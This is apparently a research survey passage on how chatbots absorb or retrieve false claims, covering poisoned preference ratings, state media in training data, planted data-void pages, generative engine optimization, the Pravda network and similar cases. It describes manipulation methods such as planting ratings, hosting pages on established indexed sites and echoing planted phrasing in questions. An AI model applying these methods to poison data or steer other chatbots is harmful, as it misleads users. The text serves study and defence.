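| Invented animal (fact) | Up to 65%, from 5% before | Little or no change |
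| False financial news (fact) | 81%, from 34% before | Little or no change |
| Insecure code (conduct) | 53% | 60% |

The ratings changed the model's choice between two given answers much more than they changed what it wrote unprompted by such a choice. When someone asked an open question about the invented animal or the financial news, the model still gave its original answers. Open-ended answers on these subjects began to change only in a preliminary test in which 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were planted, where 16% of the answers contained the planted claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to change how often a model does something it can already do than to override its knowledge with something new.

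The wag was a less successful data-void exploit than the multiple-choice result implies. Although no one else had written about the animal, a user's ratings could rarely get the model to describe it unprompted. When the researchers instead placed false statements directly in the training data, without having to get the model to produce them first, it gave the planted answer to 93% of open-ended questions. The training method could therefore teach a false fact, but an ordinary user had trouble supplying one through ratings.

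As in the gibberish test, the number of planted items mattered more than their share. With the false financial news, 100 planted ratings had a measurable effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when the researchers mixed the planted ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The effect was weaker under a second common training method, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though the researchers call the two results comparable. They tested small open models, and companies may filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot see.

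### State media and the language of the question

A government can put far more text on the web than any lone editor, and can do so without considering language models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for effects of such text in models that companies had already released. They mostly measured opinions, namely how favourably a model describes a government or its leaders.

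Waight and colleagues first compared models' answers in the languages of 37 countries. Models were more favourable towards governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The researchers note that this is only a correlation. People under a repressive government may write favourably about it for many reasons, including fear and sincere support, and a model would learn from that writing too. To look for a more direct link, the researchers turned to China, where they could identify state-scripted articles.

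They compared these articles with CulturaX, a large open corpus drawn from copies of the public web. According to Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school at one author's university, state-scripted news appeared in the training data 41 times as often as a Chinese-language comparison source. The Substack writer yaqil, in *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*, identifies that source as Chinese Wikipedia and gives the paper's figures by topic. State-coordinated text made up about 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, but between 8% and 24% of the documents about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party's central institutions.

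When the researchers asked commercial chatbots the same questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese prompts produced more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders. Differences between companies cannot explain this result, because the researchers compared answers from the same system. The comparison cannot separate the effect of state media from that of other differences between Chinese and English text, which is why the evidence from the training corpus matters.

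The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state media, and they supplied the second half substantially more often than the models in the paper. The newer models may retain more state media, or more text of every kind. The result does not show that their answers about China's leaders have become more favourable.

State media can make up a larger share of web data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which compiles 118 million articles from state media, found that they made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer building a model that can write Uyghur cannot easily discard that much of the available text, and questions asked in Uyghur are more likely to get answers that draw on state media.

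A government can also raise its topic share without publishing more, by stopping other people from publishing. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, gives Russian text about LGBT people as an example. Since Russia extended its restrictions on the subject in 2023, anyone there who publicly contradicts the official view risks prosecution, so Russian web pages on it increasingly reflect one position. The model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data and knew of no one who had done so before.

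## Pages planted for chatbots that search the web: what tests have found

Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to train a false belief into a model, but a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false claim from a single page if that page gets through every stage between the question and the answer.

### From a question to an answer

Guerra and colleagues published a page that explained why small aircraft are always red. To find out whether chatbots would draw on it, they used a question with a made-up premise: why were so many of the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow red?

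Chatbots tend to search the web when asked about such a recent event. The details of the search are usually hidden, but Guerra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's website sent a log of its searches to each user's browser. They collected these logs for 282 difficult research questions in September and October 2025. They reported this to OpenAI, which has since removed part of the log.

The logs showed that a classifier judged whether a question needed further searches. ChatGPT sent out several batches of queries, and the researchers found no reliable rule for how it worded them. The results partly overlapped with what Google returned for the same queries, but the researchers could not tell which search service had supplied them. ChatGPT then read only a small part of what it had found and cited even less. The analysis included 229 pages that ChatGPT cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but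 did not cite, so it cited about 2% of the retrieved pages.

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) described another design, close to that of Bing's chatbot at the time. One model broke the question into simpler queries, a second summarised each page the search engine returned, and a third wrote the answer from the summaries. In such a system, the model that writes the answer may never process the original page, and the summary could omit a warning at the bottom of that page.

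A page of search results would have shown the visitor that only one site, an unfamiliar one, mentioned red aircraft. A chatbot's user normally does not see the queries or the pages the system rejected, so when an answer has one link, the user cannot tell whether the system had one source available or fifty.

A chatbot's links to its sources help readers somewhat. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain said that readers who find someone boasting on their own website may suspect bias. But he added that people click on a chatbot's links less often than on search results, and that some of the linked pages do not contain the information.

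### Fifty-six invented voids

Guerra and colleagues wanted to measure how often a planted page influences a chatbot's answer. Two of them drafted 90 false claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, and assigned each to one of Golebiewski and boyd's five types of void. The other researchers discarded claims that could cause harm or did not create a real void. To check for a void, they asked ChatGPT for everything it could find on the subject and kept the claim if the search turned up little or nothing. For fragmented concepts, one of the five types, they expected ChatGPT to find material on the original concept under its usual name.

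This left 56 claims. For each one, the researchers had ChatGPT write a web page of 700 to 1,000 words, which they checked by hand. Every page contained distinctive made-up details, such as a "Prof. Benji Nato" who had studied the visibility of red aircraft in haze. If a chatbot repeated one of these details, the researchers would know it came from their page.

The researchers published the pages under three conditions, which they call levels of visibility. Twenty went on a website that was more than six years old, had links from other sites, and was indexed automatically by Google. Another 21 went on new websites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand. The last 15 went on new websites that they left for search engines to discover.

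The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims 25 days after publishing the pages. They worded each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version, which produced 56 × 3 × 3 = 504 responses.

An exploit counted as a success in the study even if the chatbot only listed a link to the page. By that broad standard, 156 of the 504 exploits (31%) succeeded. The chatbot cited the page in 144 cases, only listed the link in seven, and used the content without a link in five, all from Gemini. A user could therefore nearly always have found the claim's source by following a link.

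The planted pages were clearly the source. Before publishing them, the researchers asked ChatGPT 23 of the neutral questions. It denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to something real in the other six.

### Where the page was and what it was about

The website that hosted a page made more difference than anything else in the study.

| Chatbot | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
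|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.4% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

The zeros are probably weak evidence about the chatbots' judgement, because a page that no search service has found cannot reach the model. They do show that publishing a page is not enough to fill a data void. By contrast, Google indexed the pages on the other two kinds of site within 48 hours.

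The old website differed from the new ones in age, incoming links, hosting and indexing, so the study cannot show why it did better. With ChatGPT, pages on the old site did slightly worse than those on the new ones, so the advantage may depend on which search service a chatbot uses.

Success also varied with the type of void. The rates in this table are raw totals for each type.

| Type of void | Example | Success rate |
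|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red | 49% |
| Strategic new terms | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where sensors and tracking are switched off | 33% |
| Outdated terms | "Heart balm actions", old lawsuits over emotional harm, revived for pregnant women | 29% |
| Fragmented concepts | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 27% |
| Problematic queries | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 19% |

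The mix of websites differed between types, so Guerra and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for visibility and the other conditions. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 3.57 times the average for breaking-news claims and 0.29 times the average for problematic queries. The other three types did not differ reliably from the average.

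The researchers guess that a chatbot's search may favour recent pages, which would help a false claim about this month's air show, while a question that assumes a conspiracy may trigger a model's safeguards. The low rate for problematic queries is encouraging, because search engines have handled them badly in the past, as with "Did the Holocaust happen?" But the researchers avoided real hateful or harmful conspiracy theories for ethical reasons, so their questions were milder than the ones that made such queries notorious.

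Success varied widely among claims of the same type. One planted page presented green jackets at a New Delhi summit as political branding, and all nine responses about them counted as successes. None of the nine responses about 5G towers did, although both pages were on the old website. After allowing for everything they had varied, the researchers attributed about 37% of the remaining variation to differences between the voids, so some voids were much easier to exploit than others for reasons the researchers had not measured.

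### Whether it helps to write for chatbots

Companies that want chatbots to mention them have turned to generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of tailoring pages so that chatbots that search the web will use or cite them. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO as a way to help small businesses and other site owners, who lose visitors when a chatbot answers a question without sending the user to their pages.

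They collected 10,000 queries and the text of Google's top five results for each. For every query, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine different ways, for example in simpler language, with more statistics or with quotations. They then gave the five pages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and measured how much of the answer was about the rewritten page. Their simplest measure of a page's visibility is

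visibility = words in the sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer

If several pages support a sentence, its word count is divided equally among them. A second version gives less weight to sentences further down the answer, since readers are less likely to reach them. A third uses a language model to judge qualities such as how relevant the cited material is and how likely a reader is to click on it.

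Aggarwal and colleagues reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%, and by up to 37% in a test on the live chatbot Perplexity. These increases are relative, so a page that supplied 40 words of a 200-word answer (20% visibility) would supply 56 words (28%) after a 40% increase. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, rejects the 40% as a general claim because it is the largest gain on one measure in one set-up. The main experiment also guaranteed that the rewritten page would reach the model, which most pages fail to do.

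Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects in a later test, *C-SEO Bench*. They objected that the number of words about a page in an answer does not show whether the model prefers that page, so they measured how early the answer cited it. Their benchmark has more than 1,900 queries in six subject areas. Three areas are product recommendations (shop goods, video games and books), and the other three are questions about news, debates and general web topics.

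With GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, rewriting pages led to a statistically reliable improvement in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject, all for shop goods or video games. No method worked reliably for answering questions. No method worked reliably with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, one of the methods that looked promising in 2023, moved pages on debate topics down by an average of 0.8 places.

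The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than rewriting them. The best rewriting method moved a shop product up by an average of 0.36 places in the answer, while putting it first among the retrieved pages moved it up by 2.77. For general web questions the figures were 0.10 and 0.87. Because the search engine normally decides this order, Puerto and colleagues concluded that traditional search engine optimization still matters more than rewriting pages for chatbots.

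The benefit of rewriting also shrank as more sites did it, because one page can move up only if another moves down. When every page used the same method, the average gain fell towards zero. The tests did not include hidden instructions or other outright attacks on the model, which may work better than honest rewriting.

Most GEO benchmarks give the model a fixed set of pages, as these two did in their main experiments. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that instead publishes rewritten product pages on the live web, where a search has to find them first. This matters because, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out, changes tailored to the model that writes the answer can make a page harder to retrieve.

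Guerra and colleagues studied the same question for data voids. They first checked which of 15 page features correlated with retrieval and citation in ChatGPT's logs. Pages with accurate technical terms, statistics and references did better, while fluent pages did worse, which suggests that ChatGPT favoured specific facts over polish. This is only a correlation, though, and pages full of technical terms may simply have been the ones that answered these difficult questions.

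The researchers then built five favoured features into 46 of the planted pages and left them out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference to success. With only ten plain pages, the researchers could not rule out a small effect, but they could rule out a doubling of the odds. A likely reason is the lack of competition. A supplement seller may need statistics and a good summary to stand out among fifty pages about vitamin D, but a page about an invented supplement has no competing pages. This means a manipulator needs less work to exploit a void, since an ordinary page on an established site can do as well as an optimised one.

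### Sceptical questions and warnings

In the study, sceptical questions were only slightly less likely to get an answer that drew on the planted page, although the chatbot was more likely to add a warning. Guerra and colleagues counted as a warning any expression of doubt near the citation, such as a remark that nobody had confirmed the claim. The last column leaves out the seven responses that only listed a link.

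| Tone of the question | Exploit succeeded | Warning, where the chatbot cited or used the page |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

The differences in success between tones of question, and between chatbots, were too small to be statistically reliable. The success rate was 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the other two chatbots. The study rules out large effects of tone or model, but asking sceptically might help modestly.

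The effect on warnings was clearer. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) warned the reader. The rate was lowest for neutral questions to Gemini (one in 18) and highest for sceptical questions to ChatGPT (seven in 13). Neutral questions, probably the most common kind, drew the fewest warnings.

Warnings were more common for breaking news, the type of void with the highest success rate, and less common for outdated terms. This may be because an old term such as "heart balm actions" has a real history, so a new claim about it seems less odd than one about a professor of red aircraft. The researchers did not test this explanation.

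The words in a question mattered somewhat more than its tone. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions, success rose from 31% to 39%. Aslett and colleagues saw the same effect on Google, where people who searched with a false article's own words, such as "engineered famine", got more unreliable results. Asking the chatbots to look for newer discussions raised success only to 34%, and didn't raise it at all with ChatGPT.

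### What the success rate leaves out

The 31% success rate counts warnings and bare links, so it overstates how often chatbots endorsed a falsehood. Only 109 of the 504 responses, or 22%, cited or used the planted page and expressed no doubt about it. The researchers did not show the responses to readers, so nobody knows how many people would have believed them.

Every question also contained the planted term or premise. Guerra and colleagues assume somebody has already persuaded the user to ask about Ulvexa. They did not test broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where a planted page would probably do much worse because health agencies and hospitals have written about the subject. The results apply to people like those Tripodi met in Virginia, who heard a phrase in the media and looked it up.

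In other respects the test may have understated the danger. Each void had only one planted page, while a manipulator could publish several on different sites that appear to confirm one another. Each chatbot's outcome also changed for 14 to 18% of the voids between the last two daily runs, so somebody who asked again might get a different answer.

The study's greatest gap is that it had no comparison group of well-covered topics, so it cannot show how much of the 31% was due to the voids. Chatbots might also have cited some of the pages if there had been plenty of honest material. The researchers did attach one nonsensical claim, about acrylic nails, to a heavily covered story, the Jeffrey Epstein case. It succeeded in one of nine attempts, which is a low rate but far too little evidence for a conclusion.

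Measuring the effect of scarcity would require planting the same page alongside one, ten and a hundred honest pages on the same topic. Guerra and colleagues point out that this is difficult because topics differ in ways unrelated to how much has been written about them. It would also mean spreading falsehoods on subjects people ask about. The argument that scarcity matters therefore still depends mostly on the mechanism, since a search system that finds only one page has no alternative to select, and on the finding that GEO features had only weak effects when there were no competing pages.

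### The hot-dog champion

A journalist had already shown that a single exploit can take little work. In February 2026, Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* spending 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota, and listed some made-up reporters and a few real ones who had agreed to take part below himself.

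Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked. The trick did not work on Anthropic's Claude. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious for a while.

The subject was close to a complete data void, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's figures for searches on it were a flat line. The claim was also harmless and slightly absurd, and no honest author had any reason to contradict it, so the result does not show that a similar article would change an answer on a subject such as the side effects of a common drug.

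Germain asked his questions several times and had other people ask them too, but he did not publish a success rate. His test shows that the exploit can work quickly on widely used products, while the study by Guerra and colleagues gives a better idea of how often it works. The result with Claude is hard to interpret because Claude may have treated the article as unreliable, or its search may not have returned the article. Guerra and colleagues did not test Claude.

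A second invention was a list of traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. During Germain's interview with Scientific American, the host made a small independent check by searching for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping and reading out Google's AI Overview. It described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, neither of whom exists.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she targeted still named him as the champion. Germain thought the main reason was that other pages now supported his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated the story to explain that it was false. Newsweek's headline about Antifa and the Sutherland Springs shooting had a similar effect on Google's results in 2017. If Germain is right,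 existing pages had already filled the data void, and Notopoulos's article had to compete with them. This was only one attempt, and it may have failed for other reasons.

### An invented illness

The invented illness bixonimania shows how a planted claim can reach users who have never heard of it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team to teach students where language models get their information. The illness supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Nature, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them) in early 2024.

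Anyone who read the papers should have noticed that they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the funders included the Galactic Triad. Osmanovic Thunström recalled in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section described the patients as made up and that the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

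Nature found that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some answers followed questions that named the illness, and others followed questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The answers about symptoms matter because every question in the study by Guerra and colleagues contained the planted term. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described red eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. As she ruled these out and mentioned her screen, it moved on to other conditions and eventually reached bixonimania. Doctors have written a great deal about sore eyes, so the chatbot had many real conditions to suggest before the invented one, which came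 up once the questions had narrowed to a combination of symptoms that few other conditions explained.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the test expecting the pages to enter training data through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use, and was surprised that so few mentions were enough. But the answers of April 2024 came at most a few months after the first pages, which left very little time for a developer to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model. Copilot was also part of the search engine Bing. At least some of the early answers therefore seem more likely to have come from web search than from training, though no published evidence settles which route each chatbot used. The team reported examples rather than a rate, and the chatbots were much older than the ones Guerra and colleagues tested.

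The false illness also misled other researchers, who cited one of the preprints, presumably without having read it, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this led chatbots to present the illness more confidently, which is plausible but untested. A patient who doubted a chatbot's answer could now find support for it in a scientific journal, even though the chatbot and the journal article had both relied on the same invention.

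## Small sources in chatbots' answers outside controlled tests

Osmanovic Thunström and Germain knew which pages they had planted and what those pages contained. When a dubious claim appears in a chatbot's answer outside a test, somebody has to find out which page it came from and how it reached the model.

A link in a chatbot's answer suggests that the claim came from a web search rather than from training, although a chatbot can also attach a link to something it would have stated anyway. Dates can be better evidence, as they were for bixonimania, because a claim that is only two weeks old cannot have come from training. The most direct test is to ask again with web search switched off. If the chatbot no longer makes the claim, the claim probably came from a search.

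### Rocks and glue

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and users soon shared screenshots of bad answers. One recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Another suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors on the company's blog at the end of that month. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it. Reid called this a data void. One of the few pages on the question was an article from the satirical newspaper The Onion, which a maker of geological software had republished on its website. There is plenty of serious writing about pizza, but few cooks have advised against adding glue, and Reid blamed that error on sarcastic posts in discussion forums.

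It is clear how The Onion's article reached the answer, because Google runs the system and Reid explained that AI Overviews draw on Google's search results. The Onion's writers were not trying to influence a language model, but they had accidentally filled a data void three years before anyone noticed.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about small sources is over whether somebody is deliberately filling the web with text for language models. In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) accused the Pravda network of doing so. The network consisted of about 150 websites in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, had traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials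 and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The nonprofit inferred that the articles were probably meant for machines and called the tactic LLM grooming, meaning publishing large amounts of text in the hope that language models will absorb or retrieve it.

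NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's operators shared it. A site with 955 visitors may simply have failed to attract more.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six responses linked to the network's articles.

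Two thirds of the prompts behind NewsGuard's famous 33% figure either assumed the falsehood or asked for help spreading it, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it added a caution. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people who ask neutral questions. It also doesn't show that the network was the source. About 151 responses repeated a false claim, and at least 95 of them contained no link to the network. Some of these may have used it without citing it, since two of the chatbots did not cite sources. Others may have drawn on RT or wherever the network had copied the story from.

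In its report, NewsGuard first accuses the network of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, and later explains how propaganda can saturate training data. Some news coverage mentioned only training data, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The dates suggest that at least one of the claims reached a chatbot through search. The chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 for the false story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, too soon for the chatbot to have been trained on the article.

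### Grooming or data voids?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation. They thought chatbots cited the network when they could find nothing better, which could happen without a successful campaign to manipulate the chatbots. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question in four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

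Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to the network. Four answers did both, citing the network to support the claim. Most of the other answers that linked to the network warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented the network's pages as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that chatbots would cite the network in answers to many kinds of question if grooming had worked, but only in answers to narrow questions that reputable journalists had not covered if data voids were responsible. The results fit the data void explanation.

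| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers that linked to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims from the network's stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, three of them general, and repeated sessions of the same chatbot mostly gave the same answer, so the effective sample is smaller than 416. Copilot linked to the network 28 times, Grok six times, and ChatGPT and Gemini never. The pattern in the table therefore mostly reflects how Copilot responded to a few questions.

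Reputable outlets had written less about the narrow questions than about the general ones, and the wording of the narrow questions more closely matched the network's own stories. Guerra and colleagues found that adding phrases from a planted page to a question made chatbots more likely to use the page. Some of the links may therefore be due to matching words rather than a lack of other material. Researchers could separate these causes by asking about the same obscure claim in words that the network had not used.

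A chatbot might also have made up its answer. Alyukov and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same false claims. But two chatbots can easily agree on a yes-or-no question without sharing a source.

The low rate of support for false claims does not refute NewsGuard's 33% figure either. Alyukov and colleagues asked direct questions, while NewsGuard designed many of its prompts to draw out the falsehood. Alyukov's team also tested fewer chatbots, and did so several weeks after NewsGuard's report had given companies a reason to block the network.

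Links are also a poor guide to what a model learned in training. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to the network. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training or from guesswork. They aren't evidence of grooming, but the lack of links doesn't rule out that the network's articles influenced Gemini through training, since that would also produce false answers without links.

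### Flooding as a way to fill voids

The two explanations are compatible, because a publisher can try to groom chatbots and a data void makes the attempt more likely to work. Suppose the network publishes 100 pages about NATO's role in Ukraine and 100 about the supposed laboratories in Armenia. If there are 100,000 other pages on the first subject and two on the second, the network has published 0.1% of the pages about NATO's role and 98% of those about the laboratories. A campaign to influence chatbots through search would then show up mainly in answers to narrow questions, as the data-void explanation predicts.

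Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one did. They would expect such a campaign to concentrate on obscure stories, whereas the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a publisher this large could fill voids without targeting them, as long-tail spam does. If only 1% of 3.6 million articles were about stories that nobody else had covered, 36,000 articles would land in voids.

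NewsGuard's own account moved closer to this view. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of the March report, described how propagandists exploit gaps in coverage. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen and reported that a Russian strike had killed him in Ukraine. The name had belonged to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so the false story had almost no competing coverage, and several chatbots repeated it. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which journalists had covered in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

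Sadeghi also pointed to tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. These languages have fewer reliable sources, and the network publishes in several of them.

The remaining disagreement is about intention and how much the campaign matters. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network's claims do harm only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, so alarming reports can help them. NewsGuard has an interest in the opposite conclusion because it sells AI companies data for detecting false claims.

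It is still uncertain whether the network has influenced any model through training. If its 3.6 million articles averaged 500 tokens, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.018% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. That is 18 times the share of medical misinformation that affected models in Alber and colleagues' experiment. But the articles cover thousands of subjects, and a developer would remove many of them as duplicates or junk. Slocum and colleagues usually needed at least 2,000 documents to make a model favour one false fact, and the network may not have that many distinct articles on most of its claims.

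Some of the Pravda network's material could enter a training corpus indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia editors had used the network's pages as sources. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose training data excluded the network's sites as a precaution, which does not show that the sites had changed another model. Comparing models trained before and after the network began to publish, with web search switched off, would give stronger evidence. Waight and colleagues used the contents of an open corpus to make a similar case about Chinese state media.

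### Later audits

In an October 2025 audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 broader questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Of the 300 responses, 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network.

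The small number of Pravda links fits the data-void explanation, because subjects such as peace talks and refugees have plenty of coverage. But the audit left out Copilot, which had supplied most of the links in the earlier study. ISD concluded that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the other Russian sources. Chatbots cited state-linked sources 11% of the time when questions were neutral and 24% of the time when questions demanded material to support a pro-Russian view. RT and Sputnik are large outlets that cover the war every day, so a search can return their articles even on a topic that many others have covered. ISD suggested that voids might explain why questions about Ukrainian conscription drew more of these citations than questions about refugees, but it did not measure how much had been written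 on either topic. It also counted citations rather than false statements, and a chatbot may cite RT only to report what the Russian government claims.

NewsGuard continued to test chatbots on false claims in the news, most of which had no particular connection to the Pravda network. The share of responses that repeated a false claim varied a lot between rounds. It was 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 35% for August in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and above 28% for January 2026 in *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January round used only ten claims, so a single easy or difficult one could noticeably change the result.

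The August 2025 report compared its 35% rate of false answers with 18% a year earlier and connected the rise with the spread of web search. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses were debunks, so their share must have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose less, from 26% to 35%.

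Late in April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, which had repeated the fewest false claims in seven earlier audits. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* that it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 responses to prompts that imitated ordinary users and in two of 10 responses to prompts that imitated propagandists. They call this a sharp increase, but with so few prompts, one or two answers can change the rates a lot.

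Claude repeated a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month as they tried to cross the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Eleven of the network's sites had carried the claim, as had other pro-Kremlin sources, and Claude linked to one of the eleven. Another false claim was that the French magazine Le Point had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. Le Point had published no such report, so only the propagandists had reason to write about the claim until a fact-checker noticed it.

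These answers almost certainly came from search. The claims had spread between January and April 2026, and Claude linked to pages that contained them. A search engine can easily find claims that appear on eleven sites, but a model probably wouldn't learn them in training from so few.

Criticism of the network may have made it easier to find. Marc Faddoul, the director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the network often link to it. PageRank counts critical links too, so these articles could raise the network's sites in search results. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains Claude's answers.

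### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia launched in October 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, is openly published and well known, unlike the Pravda network. A language model writes its articles, and readers can suggest changes but cannot edit the text. One company's software can therefore supply much of what a search finds on a subject that few others have covered.

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The subjects included salaries in Iran's Basij militia and the life of the British historian Richard Evans. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked it to repeat well-known falsehoods about the attack on the US Capitol or about HIV.

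This contrast resembles the one between narrow and general questions about Ukraine, but a scarcity of sources is again only one possible explanation. In its questions about the Capitol and HIV, the newspaper asked directly for misinformation, which could have triggered safeguards that a question about militia salaries would not. The newspaper also chose its questions to investigate Grokipedia, so the nine citations it found can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users see Grokipedia cited.

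Material from Grokipedia probably reached GPT-5.2's answers through web search. The answers linked to the site, and the model came out less than two months after Grokipedia launched, which left little time to train it on the articles. Later models may also have learned from Grokipedia in training, but links in their answers would not show this.

### The Ballot Brief

Ben Torres Ezrick, a former senior employee of Google and Zoom, wanted to give American voters one place to look up candidates. He used AI agents to search the web and compile profiles of thousands of candidates for his website, the Ballot Brief, which he hoped both people and chatbots would use. A Washington Post investigation by Duncan and Schaul (2026), *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's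 Copilot cited it in 75%.

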